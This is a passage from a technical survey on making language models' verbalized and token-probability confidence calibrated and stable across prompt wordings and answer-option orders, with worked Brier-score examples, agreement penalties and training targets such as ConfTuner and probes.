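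For two templates with equal weights, the Brier identity gives a short proof. In Murphy's decomposition, a calibrated forecast has a reliability term of zero and a resolution equal to its own variance over questions. Its Brier score is therefore uncertainty minus that variance. Let $V_A$ and $V_B$ be the variances of the two templates, and let $D$ be the average squared difference between them. The variance across two prompts is a quarter of their squared difference, so the Brier score of the average is

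$$\text{uncertainty} - \frac{V_A + V_B}{2} - \frac{D}{4}.$$

To be calibrated, the average would need a variance of $(V_A + V_B)/2 + D/4$. Both templates have the same mean, the overall accuracy, so the average's actual variance is $(V_A + V_B)/2 - D/4$. These are equal only if $D$ is zero, meaning that the templates never disagree. In the example, the average would need a variance of 0.015 to be calibrated, but its variance is 0.005.

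Recalibrating the averaged forecasts can restore calibration. Changing the average from 0.8 to 0.9 in group 1 and from 0.6 to 0.5 in group 4 brings the ECE back to zero and lowers the Brier score to 0.190, better than any of the earlier scores. Ranjan and Gneiting recalibrate by fitting a curve to the averaged forecasts. Unlike averaging alone, this requires correctness labels.

Averaging can also improve calibration. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, notes Hora's finding that it may help when the individual forecasts are overconfident. Suppose the templates use 0.9 and 0.5 in place of 0.8 and 0.6, and accuracy in the four groups is 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. Each template then has an ECE of 0.15 and a Brier score of 0.230. The averages are 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, with an ECE of 0.05 and a Brier score of 0.210. Averaging helps here because the templates' confidences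 are too extreme at both ends, and it moves them to 0.7 in the two groups where the templates disagree.

Language models are mostly overconfident in a different way, with verbalized confidence that tends to be too high on nearly every question, including hard ones. If one prompt yields 0.95 and another 0.90 for answers that are right a third of the time, the average is 0.925, still far too high.

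### Using disagreement as evidence

Disagreement between prompts can reveal errors, though averaging treats it as noise. If two forecasts for the same answers differ, at least one must be wrong, and correctness labels can show which. Roth and colleagues built a correction procedure on this observation. It was designed for forecasting models in general, but it also applies to confidence under two templates, as long as both lead to the same answers.

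The procedure works as follows:

1. Choose a tolerance ε and find all questions on which the two forecasts differ by more than ε. Let α be their share of all questions.
2. Split them into those where the first forecast is higher and those where the second is higher. The larger part contains at least α/2 of all questions.
3. Compare the accuracy in that part with the average of each forecast. The two averages differ by more than ε, so at least one of them is wrong by more than ε/2.
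4. Shift the wrong forecast on those questions until its average matches the accuracy. This lowers its Brier score by the share of questions times the squared error, which is at least (α/2)(ε/2)² = αε²/8.
5. Repeat until few large differences remain.

The procedure can't run forever, because every correction lowers one of the two Brier scores and neither can fall below zero. Roth and colleagues conclude that if two equally accurate forecasts differ substantially, at least one can be improved. Estimating accuracy from a sample introduces some error, but the number of labelled examples needed depends on how closely the forecasts should agree, not on the size or complexity of the models.

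Applied to templates A and B with a tolerance of 0.05, the procedure lowers A from 0.8 to 0.7 in group 2, for a gain of 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025, and then raises B from 0.6 to 0.7. It makes the opposite corrections in group 3. Both templates now give 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, with a Brier score of 0.195 and an ECE of 0.05. These values match the simple average of the templates only because accuracy in groups 2 and 3 was halfway between them. If accuracy in group 2 had been 0.62, the procedure would have lowered A to 0.62 and left B at 0.6, which is within the tolerance. The average would still have been 0.7.

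The templates now agree, but they are less calibrated than before. The procedure stops once they agree, so it never examines groups 1 and 4, where both templates are off by 0.1 in the same direction. Roth and colleagues stress this limit. Every correction moves a forecast closer to the truth, but the forecasts may agree long before they are accurate.

A stricter kind of calibration does imply agreement. Roth and colleagues describe a test by Feinberg and Stewart (2008) that checks calibration within each combination of two forecasts, such as all questions where A gives 0.8 and B gives 0.6. Those questions have a single accuracy, so if both templates pass the test, their forecasts must both equal that accuracy and therefore agree. The Merge algorithm of Garg and colleagues (2019) produces a forecast that is calibrated in this stricter sense. On the example, it would give 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and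 0.5, with an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.190.

The stricter test needs a lot of data when there are many prompts. Two templates with twenty confidence values each have 400 combinations, and five have 3.2 million, most of which would contain no labelled examples.

These guarantees cover corrections to forecasts a model has already made, and they don't carry over directly to fine-tuning, which changes the model itself. Roth and colleagues explain that their corrected forecasts can fall outside the class of models that produced the originals, and that restricting the class allows equally accurate models to keep disagreeing. A language model fine-tuned on the same labels could fail to reach the corrected values.

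Disagreement that remains can still be useful. Roth and colleagues suggest spending more time and expert attention on people about whom two good models disagree, which is practical because there are few of them. Similarly, a program could send an answer for checking when the model's confidence in it changes with the prompt. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) mentions an extension by Du and colleagues (2024) that makes forecasts agree on the best action as well as on the probabilities. This suits systems that compare confidence with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.75, for example, a difference between 0.74 and 0.76 matters more than one between 0.80 and 0.90.

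### Steady confidence and poor calibration

Xia and colleagues simulated four artificial ways of assigning confidence, using 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Each question had a random difficulty that set the chance of each answer being right.

| Predictor | Confidence it assigns | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
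| Constant | The chance of a right answer to that question | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Random | 1 with that chance, otherwise 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Prior | 0.5 for everything | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The constant predictor gives every answer to a question the same confidence, but that confidence reflects the question's difficulty, which is enough for a near-perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83. The simulation didn't vary the prompts, but as long as rewording leaves a question's difficulty unchanged, the oracle, the constant predictor and the prior would each show perfect agreement across equivalent prompts. Measuring agreement therefore wouldn't distinguish them, even though the oracle is always right about its answers and the prior carries no information.

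Among real models and methods, agreement predicts calibration only weakly. Xia and colleagues ranked combinations of model and confidence method by each metric and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and 0 for unrelated rankings.

| Agreement compared with | Kendall's τ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | −0.10 | −0.17 to −0.03 |
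| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.08 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | −0.33 | −0.39 to −0.27 |
| Sensitivity (higher is better) | −0.47 | −0.53 to −0.40 |

Higher agreement went with a slightly better ECE, but not with a better Brier score. Its correlation with AUROC was stronger, but negative (τ = −0.33). Ignoring ties, this means that in about two thirds of pairs, the combination with higher agreement was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For comparison, ECE and the Brier score had a τ of 0.64 with each other.

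Results on PopQA, averaged over models, show how far apart these properties can be.

| Method | Agreement | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score, computed from the model's attention heads | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Calib1, a separate model trained to predict correctness | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| Platt scaling | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
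| SAPLMA | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.88 |

The first four methods had almost the same agreement, but their ECEs ranged from 0.05 to 0.61. SAPLMA, a probe that reads the end of the answer, had the lowest agreement of the ten methods tested on PopQA but the best Brier score and AUROC. The correlations compare different methods and models, so they don't show how calibration would change if training made one model's confidence more consistent.

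*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation* found a similar pattern in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's stated confidence and its probability of "True" changed by only 0.025 on average between paraphrases. A third measure, SliCK, is the share of sixteen sampled answers that have the same meaning, and it changed by 0.163. But SliCK was better calibrated on a separate set of 1,500 factual questions. Its root-mean-square calibration error, which is similar to ECE but gives large gaps more weight, was 0.251, against 0.778 and 0.700 for the other two. Its AUROC was also much higher, at 0.825 against 0.559 and 0.596. The two steadier methods gave values near the extremes, mostly close to 1, almost regardless of whether the answer was right.

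Some of SliCK's variation probably comes from sampling. If a model gives one answer half the time, two independent sets of sixteen samples will differ in that answer's share by about 0.14 on average, even with the same prompt. The 0.163 may therefore overstate the effect of paraphrasing.

Calibration can improve while sensitivity to wording barely changes. When the researchers asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to think step by step, its calibration error fell from 0.271 to 0.212, but its average change between paraphrases fell only from 0.498 to 0.488. This test used only 200 questions per task.

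### When consistent answers are wrong

A popular confidence score is the share of sampled answers that match, on the assumption that a model repeats an answer because it is right. Ding (2026) tested that assumption on 265,000 sampled answers in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course wrote their own prompts and drew fifty answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. Ding treated the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence in it, and did not measure verbalized confidence.

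The results below are for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options each. The last column covers the results in which at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer.

| Model and prompt | Average share of matching samples | Accuracy of the most common answer | ECE | Wrong among high-agreement results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 50% |
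| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 48% |

GPT-4.1, the largest model, was the most self-consistent and the worst calibrated. In 77% of results, at least 80% of its samples matched, and nearly half of those answers were wrong. It is fairest to compare it with the model in the second row, because participants ran both on the same questions, while differences from the other rows partly reflect different questions.

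Within a single model, though, an answer was more likely to be correct when more of the samples matched. The correlation between the share of matching samples and correctness was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. But a model that is more consistent than another need not be more accurate or better calibrated.

The course participants hadn't recorded which versions of the models they used, so Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions, 48 questions and twenty samples per question. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed more often than the mini model's (0.89 against 0.82), while both models had an accuracy of 0.48. GPT-4.1 also had a higher ECE (0.41 against 0.34), but the test was too small to rule out chance. Ding suggests that post-training may concentrate probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be correct,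 but did not test this explanation.

Participants wrote their own prompts, so the study also gives indirect evidence about rewording. For 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 gave a confident wrong answer to every participant who tried them. Most questions had only two or three participants, and a few of the official answers appear to be mistaken, but many of the errors were evidently not caused by one particular prompt.

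Reordering the options was more disruptive. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions twice and sampled fifty answers each time. The content of the most common answer stayed the same for only 35% of questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. High agreement among samples under one order can therefore reflect a preference for a letter, and is weak evidence that the model would choose the same content under another order.

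A smaller check on three Claude models gave a similar ranking. The largest, Claude Opus 4.7, had the highest share of matching samples (0.94), but was less accurate than the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.58 against 0.63) and had a higher ECE (0.35 against 0.24). Ding used only ten samples per question and could not control the sampling settings, so the numbers aren't comparable with those for GPT-4.1.

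Agreement between different models is not reliable evidence of correctness either. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong, whereas their general preferences among wrong options would predict about 5. The excess was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5 (10 of 15) but uncertain for Opus (6 of 12). Repeated samples from one model also shared errors. In the TriviaQA experiment with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, all three further samples repeated the original mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet 5's eight.

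## Choosing a target confidence and penalising disagreement

Prompts can agree on a confidence that is far too high, so an objective for stable confidence needs two parts. The anchor loss ties confidence to whether answers are right, and the agreement penalty grows when confidence in the same answer differs across equivalent prompts:

$$\text{loss} = \text{anchor loss} + \lambda \times \text{agreement penalty}.$$

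The weight λ sets how heavily training penalises disagreement relative to poor calibration. The anchor loss also needs a target confidence, which can come from four sources that differ in cost and in the errors they pass on to the trained model.

| Target | Correctness labels | Answers per question | Error it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome of one answer | One per training question | 1 | Grading mistakes, and a confidence level suited to the training questions |
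| Share of sampled answers that match | None | 10 to 20 in the studies below | High confidence in repeated mistakes |
| Average confidence over several wordings | None | One per wording | Overconfidence that all wordings share |
| Probe on internal states | Enough to fit the probe | 1, plus those used to fit the probe | High confidence in some consistent mistakes |

### The outcome of each answer

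The simplest target is the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, even when the answer had a 70% chance of being right. These targets work with a proper scoring rule because the expected score is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied this to verbalized confidence, using one answer and one correctness label per training question.

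Their prompt asks for a short answer and then a confidence, such as "Confidence: 80%". Just before the number, the model has a logit (an unnormalised score) for every token it could write next. ConfTuner keeps only the logits $f_0, \dots, f_N$ of the number tokens and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(f_i)}{\sum_{j=0}^{N}\exp(f_j)}.$$

Token $i$ stands for a confidence of $i/N$. The Llama model in the study used the numbers 0 to 100, and the Qwen and Ministral models used 0 to 9. The tokenized Brier score is the squared error of each number the model could write, weighted by the probability of writing it:

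$$\ell(q, y) = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2,$$

where $y$ is the outcome. Suppose the model puts 20% on "60", 50% on "80" and 30% on "100". The loss is 0.052 if the answer is right and 0.692 if it is wrong.

To see why this loss favors the true probability, let η be the chance that the answer is right. Writing a confidence $p$ costs $(1-p)^2$ with probability η and $p^2$ otherwise, so the expected cost is

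$$\eta(1-p)^2 + (1-\eta)p^2 = (p-\eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $p$, so the number closest to η has the lowest expected loss. If η is 2/3, writing 67% gives an expected loss of about 0.22, and writing 100% gives 0.33. The expected tokenized Brier score is a weighted average of these losses, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the token with the lowest loss. Li and colleagues prove this as their main theorem.

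The loss also equals the Brier score of the average confidence plus the variance of the model's distribution over the numbers, so it falls when the model concentrates on one number. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes a setup that doesn't reward this concentration. It takes the probability-weighted average of the tokens 0 to 9 as the confidence and trains it with binary cross-entropy, another proper scoring rule, so a model that puts half its probability on 0 and half on 9 has the same loss as one that splits it between 4 and 5. This is harmless if a program reads the average, but not if a user reads the one number the model writes.

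The theorem describes the best output for one fixed input. In training, each question comes with a single outcome, so the model can only learn η as an average over questions that it represents in similar ways. Two templates can therefore both be calibrated and still disagree, like templates A and B in the previous section. The tokenized Brier score has no term that compares wordings, so it does not directly correct such disagreement.

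### What ConfTuner changed

Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require several reasoning steps. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They then tested the models' verbalized confidence on new HotpotQA questions and four other question sets.

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA, before → after | Average ECE on five sets | Average AUROC on five sets |
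|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 |

The gains are uneven. The Qwen model's AUROC improved, but its confidence was still off by 42 points on average on the kind of question it trained on. Accuracy also rose or fell by up to 6 points, so training the confidence changed some answers. With this target, the model also learns a confidence level that depends on the training questions. The Llama model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.231 when it was trained on grade-school mathematics, compared with 0.041 when it was trained on HotpotQA.

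Li and colleagues also tested formats that the models had not seen in training. When asked for "high", "medium" or "low" instead of a number, the three models had an average AUROC of 0.63 to 0.66, up from 0.52 to 0.57 before training. On one of the five sets, the Ministral model's AUROC was 0.50, so its ratings separated correct from incorrect answers no better than chance. They also asked the Llama model to express its uncertainty in free wording, which GPT-4o converted to numbers. This gave an ECE of 0.148, compared with 0.108 for written numbers and 0.191 for the untrained model's free wording. Placing the confidence before the answer raised ECE to 0.177.

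These results suggest that much of the improvement carries over to new elicitation prompts. They don't show that a model gives similar confidence on the same question across formats, because each test scores one format over a whole question set.

### The share of answers that match

The confidence target can also come from the model's own answers. A researcher samples many answers to a question, counts the share that have the same meaning, and trains the model to state that share as its confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tried this with the small model Gemma 3 4B, training it on the most common answer and a confidence target. The pre-registered version of the experiment failed.

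The samples can come from different wordings as well as from repeated runs of one prompt. In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) had models rewrite each multiple-choice question ten times, for example by swapping words for synonyms or making the question longer. The models then answered each version without random sampling, and the confidence was the share of versions that produced the most common answer. This involved no training. *SPUQ* (2024) similarly changes the prompt, samples answers and combines them into one estimate.

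Yang and colleagues compared their share with the models' token probabilities on nine combinations of model and question set, choosing a rewriting rule for each. The share had a higher AUROC in all nine and a lower ECE in eight, but a better Brier score in only two, mainly because rewriting reduced accuracy. Mistral-7B answered 74% of one set of science questions correctly in their original wording, but only 60% by majority vote over longer versions. The researchers suggest that some rewrites destroyed the meaning of the question.

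They also explain why the share should resemble a probability. Suppose each rewrite adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the question, and the model answers A whenever the representation falls on A's side of a boundary. If the noise across the boundary follows a standard logistic distribution, the chance that the model answers A equals the probability that its last layer gives to A at the average representation. The share of rewrites answered A therefore estimates the model's token probability without access to it, whether or not A is correct.

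A model trained on this target will become highly confident in mistakes that it repeats, and Ding's experiments show that such mistakes can be common. *Learning to Generate Verbalized Confidences* describes a correction that uses held-out data to map raw uncertainty estimates to meaningful probabilities, then fine-tunes the model on examples with those probabilities. This requires labels again, although a small labelled set may be enough.

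### The average over several wordings

Suppose four wordings of the planet question lead to "Mercury" with confidences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6. Their average, 0.75, can serve as a teacher, the value the model trains toward under every wording. This requires only one answer per wording and no correctness labels. Reaching the target would lower the average Brier score by the variance of the confidences across the wordings.

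*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for a variant of SPUQ that computes such an average over the original prompt and $M$ altered ones:

$$C(x) = \frac{1}{M+1}\sum_{i=0}^{M} C_{VC}(x_i, y_i),$$

where $C_{VC}$ is the verbalized confidence in answer $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$. Each confidence belongs to whatever answer that prompt produced. If one of the prompts leads to "Venus", the formula mixes confidence in Venus with confidence in Mercury, so a teacher for training should average only over answers with the same meaning.

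Averaging cannot remove an error that every confidence shares. Li and colleagues included a baseline that asks the untrained model for answers and confidences three times and averages the confidences. Average ECE fell only slightly, from 0.277 to 0.276 for Llama, from 0.378 to 0.360 for Qwen and from 0.439 to 0.417 for Ministral. The baseline repeated requests without rewording them, but the same problem applies to averaging across paraphrases.

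### A probe on internal states

A probe can find information about correctness that a model's verbalized confidence lacks. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied two models that write out their reasoning before they answer, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Their probe was a logistic regression on the internal state just before the answer, fitted using 10,000 labelled TriviaQA questions. For Qwen, the probe's ECE on new TriviaQA questions was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for verbalized confidence. On a different set of factual questions, the probe's ECE was 0.014, compared with 0.529 for verbalized confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a smaller gap for an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model, with an ECE of 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for verbalized confidence.

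Using the probe directly requires access to the model's internals. Xi and colleagues used it only to prepare training data:

1. They sampled 20 replies to each training question.
2. The probe scored each reply, and they replaced the confidence in the reply with that score. In one reply the model named York as the first British European City of Culture (it was Glasgow) with a confidence of 85, and they changed both mentions of that number to 66.
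3. Another model checked whether the reasoning still fitted the new number, so that "definitely true" would not stand beside a 35.
4. They fine-tuned a base model of the same family on the replies that passed.

The trained model then writes its own confidence without a probe.

In *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, Cacioli (2026) used probe scores as confidence targets for LoRA training in eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Before training, the models' verbalized confidence averaged about 95% to 99%, while probes separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88 in seven of the eight. After training, verbalized confidence in models with up to 32 billion parameters recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. At 70 billion parameters, a two-stage version closed only 66% of the gap, and only when Cacioli read the confidence from the probabilities of the confidence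 tokens. These results are about discrimination, and the reported ECE of 0.042 came after Platt scaling.

The probe also makes errors. Its scores mainly separate questions that a model can answer from those it can't. Xi and colleagues found that it only weakly ranked right answers above wrong ones to the same question, with an AUROC of 0.65 for Qwen. When Qwen gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question under every option order, the probe's average score was still 0.67. A model trained on these scores will keep such misconceptions.

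### Comparing the targets

Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA with several targets and measured its verbalized confidence on three other sets of factual questions.

| Target | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.542 | 0.468 | 0.715 |
| Accuracy over the sampled answers | 0.227 | 0.220 | 0.747 |
| Share of matching answers | 0.236 | 0.222 | 0.753 |
| Outcome, with ConfTuner's loss | 0.125 | 0.136 | 0.815 |
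| Probe score of each answer | 0.113 | 0.147 | 0.783 |
| Average probe score per question | 0.099 | 0.141 | 0.785 |

The average probe score is the closest test here of an averaged teacher, although it averages over repeated samples, not wordings. It improved on the individual scores for Qwen and Ministral. The gain was larger for Ministral, where ECE fell from 0.140 to 0.089.

The accuracy target estimated the model's accuracy on the training questions better than the probe did, yet it produced a worse-calibrated model. To find out why, the researchers combined the ranking of training answers from one target with the confidence values from the other. ECE was 0.145 with the probe's ranking and the accuracy target's values, and 0.233 with the accuracy target's ranking and the probe's values. They suggest that a model can learn the probe's ranking because that ranking comes from its own internal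 state, but can only memorise differences in accuracy that this state does not encode.

ConfTuner trains on single outcomes, which are noisier targets than an accuracy over many samples, but it did far better. One possible reason is the loss. The models with the other targets were trained to reproduce a written number, and that loss doesn't treat 81 as closer than 10 to a target of 80. The comparison isn't clean, because the ConfTuner result comes from one run and a different starting model.

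ConfTuner also trained only the final confidence number. Some replies state a confidence during the reasoning too, and after ConfTuner training the two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28% of these replies. The rate was 0.5% in the original model and 0.1% after training on individual probe scores, where the researchers had rewritten both numbers. Training only the final number can therefore make it disagree with the confidence stated earlier in the reply.

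### Penalising the difference

The most direct penalty for disagreement between two wordings is the squared difference $(c_1 - c_2)^2$, and for more than two it is the variance around their mean. By the Brier identity in the previous section, a Brier anchor applied to every wording already includes this variance with a weight of 1 when the answer stays the same. Adding the variance penalty with weight λ therefore only raises the total weight to 1 + λ. For confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 in a right answer, the loss is 0.085 without the extra penalty and 0.13 with λ = 2.

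Increasing λ can make confidence less accurate. For templates A and B, suppose fine-tuning cannot teach the model to use the same evidence under both. Under each template, the model can then only assign confidence $0.7 + d$ to that template's stronger half of the questions and $0.7 - d$ to its weaker half. The loss is lowest at $d = 0.2/(2+\lambda)$. With λ = 0 the confidences are 0.8 and 0.6. With λ = 2 they are 0.75 and 0.65, so the templates disagree by half as much, but the Brier score rises from 0.200 to 0.2025. As λ grows further, every confidence approaches 0.7. The penalty makes confidence more accurate only if the model can learn to combine the evidence from both templates.

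KL divergence is an alternative to the squared difference. It measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. For confidence, the distribution has two outcomes, right and wrong:

$$\mathrm{KL}(c_1 \,\|\, c_2) = c_1\ln\frac{c_1}{c_2} + (1-c_1)\ln\frac{1-c_1}{1-c_2}.$$

KL divergence depends on direction. It is 0.23 from a confidence of 0.9 to one of 0.6, and 0.31 from 0.6 to 0.9. Adding the two gives a symmetric penalty. KL also penalises differences more heavily near the ends of the scale, which matters because verbalised confidence tends to lie there. The squared difference between 0.90 and 0.99 is the same as between 0.50 and 0.59, but the symmetric KL is 0.216 for the first pair and 0.033 for the second. The symmetric KL is infinite if one confidence is exactly 0 or 1 and the other is different, so a training program has to keep confidences slightly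 away from 0 and 1.

The penalty could also be the KL divergence between the two distributions over confidence tokens, but this ignores the order of the numbers. If the model puts almost all its probability on "80" for one wording and "81" for the other, the penalty is about as large as it would be for "80" and "10". KL divergence also can't be computed when one prompt asks for numbers and the other for words, unless both are first converted to the same scale.

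Either penalty can be symmetric, moving both confidences toward each other, or one-sided, holding one constant and moving only the other toward it. The one-sided form makes sense when the fixed confidence is more trustworthy, such as an average over wordings or the confidence under a prompt that a researcher has already calibrated. If the fixed side is overconfident, the model will become overconfident on the other wordings too.

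### Self-consistency as a general objective

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that developers should train language models for self-consistency, and they give a general form for such penalties. A consistency function φ compares the outputs for related inputs. It is 0 if the outputs have the required relation and −1 if they don't. For paraphrases, the function requires that two prompts with the same meaning lead to equivalent outputs. As written, this concerns answers, but setting $\varphi = -(c_1 - c_2)^2$ turns it into a penalty on confidence. In the regularizer form, the training program solves

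$$\max_\theta\;\bigl[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi]\bigr],$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ is an ordinary objective that judges each output separately. The ordinary objective is there to rule out trivial solutions.

Another form, posterior regularization, finds the distribution $q$ closest to the model's own among those that satisfy the constraint, and then moves the model toward it:

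$$\max_\theta\;\Bigl[\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \min_{q \in Q}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)\Bigr].$$

Here $Q$ is the set of consistent distributions and $p_\theta$ is the model's distribution. Pres and colleagues print a plus sign before the KL term, but their description requires a minus, because maximising with a plus would reward distance from the consistent distribution.

Using this form to train answers to agree can raise token-probability confidence whether or not the answer is right. Suppose "Mercury" has a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under another, and "Venus" has the rest. Two independent answers are both Mercury with probability 0.54, both Venus with probability 0.04, and different otherwise. The closest distribution in which the answers always match keeps the first two cases in the same proportion, so Mercury gets 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.93. This is higher than under either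 wording, and the calculation doesn't use the right answer.

The framework treats calibration as a separate case, in which φ is a proper scoring rule that compares stated confidence with accuracy over several sampled answers. Pres and colleagues note that this case, unlike their other examples, needs an external source of truth. They propose training for consistency either alongside ordinary objectives or afterwards with a limit on how far the model may drift. They leave open how much consistency training would harm tasks that benefit from flexible behavior.

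### Sampled text and token distributions

How a training program reads a model's confidence determines how it can train that confidence. Suppose the model samples "80" as its confidence. A tiny change in the weights slightly alters the probability of writing "80", but the written number either stays at 80 or jumps to another value, so the squared error has no useful slope. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by using the score as a reward and raising the probability of replies with higher rewards than others. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) trains the expression of confidence this way. The method works with any text, but it requires fresh samples throughout training, and a few samples give only a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to change the weights.

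With a distribution over number tokens, the program can calculate the expected score exactly, since it has at most 101 terms. The slope with respect to the logit of token $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_i} = q_i\left[\left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2 - \ell\right].$$

A training step raises the logits of numbers whose squared error is below the average and lowers the others. In the example with 60, 80 and 100, if the answer is wrong, the errors are 0.36, 0.64 and 1, and the average error is 0.692. The step therefore lowers the logit of "100" and raises the other two, "60" the most. The average confidence is also a smooth function of the logits, so the program can differentiate an agreement penalty in the same way.

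Reinforcement learning remains useful when the objective depends on freely written text or on which answers the model samples. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that a Llama model already trained with reinforcement learning for verbalized confidence still varied in its confidence among sampled replies with the same meaning. This is a reason to train the answers themselves, and their method does so without training any stated confidence. It samples eight answers per question, rewards right answers for matching the others and wrong answers for differing from them, and adds an ordinary reward for being right.

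This method computes confidence from semantic entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are in meaning. If all eight answers have the same meaning, the confidence is 1. If five are "Mercury" and three are "Venus", it is about 0.52. Each "Mercury" matches four of the other seven answers and gets an agreement reward of 4/7, while each "Venus", the wrong answer, differs from five and gets 5/7. Without the reward for correctness, the wrong answer would therefore earn more. Average expected calibration error (ECE) over four question sets fell from 0.173 to 0.108 for Llama, from 0.259 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.201 to 0.130 for Mistral.

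### One training step

A training step that combines an outcome target with a penalty on verbalized confidence could work as follows.

1. Make wordings. Write several versions of the question and vary the template and the elicitation prompt, then discard versions that change the meaning.
2. Answer. Let the model answer each version, add the text that introduces the confidence, and read its distribution over the confidence tokens. Convert each distribution to an average between 0 and 1.
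3. Group by answer meaning. Yu and colleagues go through the answers in order and put each one into the first group whose first member has the same meaning, or start a new group. They use this rule because pairwise judgements can conflict: A may match B and B may match C while A doesn't match C.
4. Score. Label each group right or wrong and compute the tokenized Brier score for each answer.
5. Penalise. Compute the variance of confidence within each group. A group with one answer has no penalty.
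6. Update. Add the two parts and adjust the weights, treating the answers as fixed text. An additional loss on ordinary text can preserve the reply format. Li and colleagues needed one for Llama, which otherwise sometimes left out its confidence or repeated itself, but it worsened ECE for Qwen and Ministral.

Suppose four versions of a prompt yield "Mercury" at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and "Venus" at 0.6, and each confidence distribution puts all its probability on a single number. The average Brier score is 0.125. The variance within the Mercury group is 0.0067, so the penalty pulls 0.9 down and 0.7 up, toward 0.8. The Brier score pulls all three up because Mercury is right, and pulls Venus down. Without grouping by answer, the penalty would pull Venus up toward the overall mean of 0.75, even though Venus is wrong and the anchor loss pulls it down.

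When the answers vary a lot, many groups will have only one member, so the penalty will have few confidences to compare. A program can instead insert the same answer after every version of the question and compare the model's confidence in it across versions. Every version then contributes to the penalty, but the model would not have given that answer to some of them.

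## Training for the same confidence under every order of answer options

A program can list every order of a question's answer options, which it cannot do for paraphrases. Four options have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, all equivalent as long as no option refers to another by its letter, like "both A and B". Multiple choice also avoids a problem with the agreement penalty, which cannot compare confidence when two prompts lead to different answers. The model gives every option a probability under every order, so a program can compare the model's token-probability confidence in "Mercury" across orders, even if the model chooses "Venus" under one of them.

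### How a preferred letter shifts confidence

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested twenty models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. Llama-30B correctly answered 53.1% of the questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, when the options were in their original order. Moving every right answer to position A raised its accuracy to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. On a sample with the right answers spread evenly over the letters, the model chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%.

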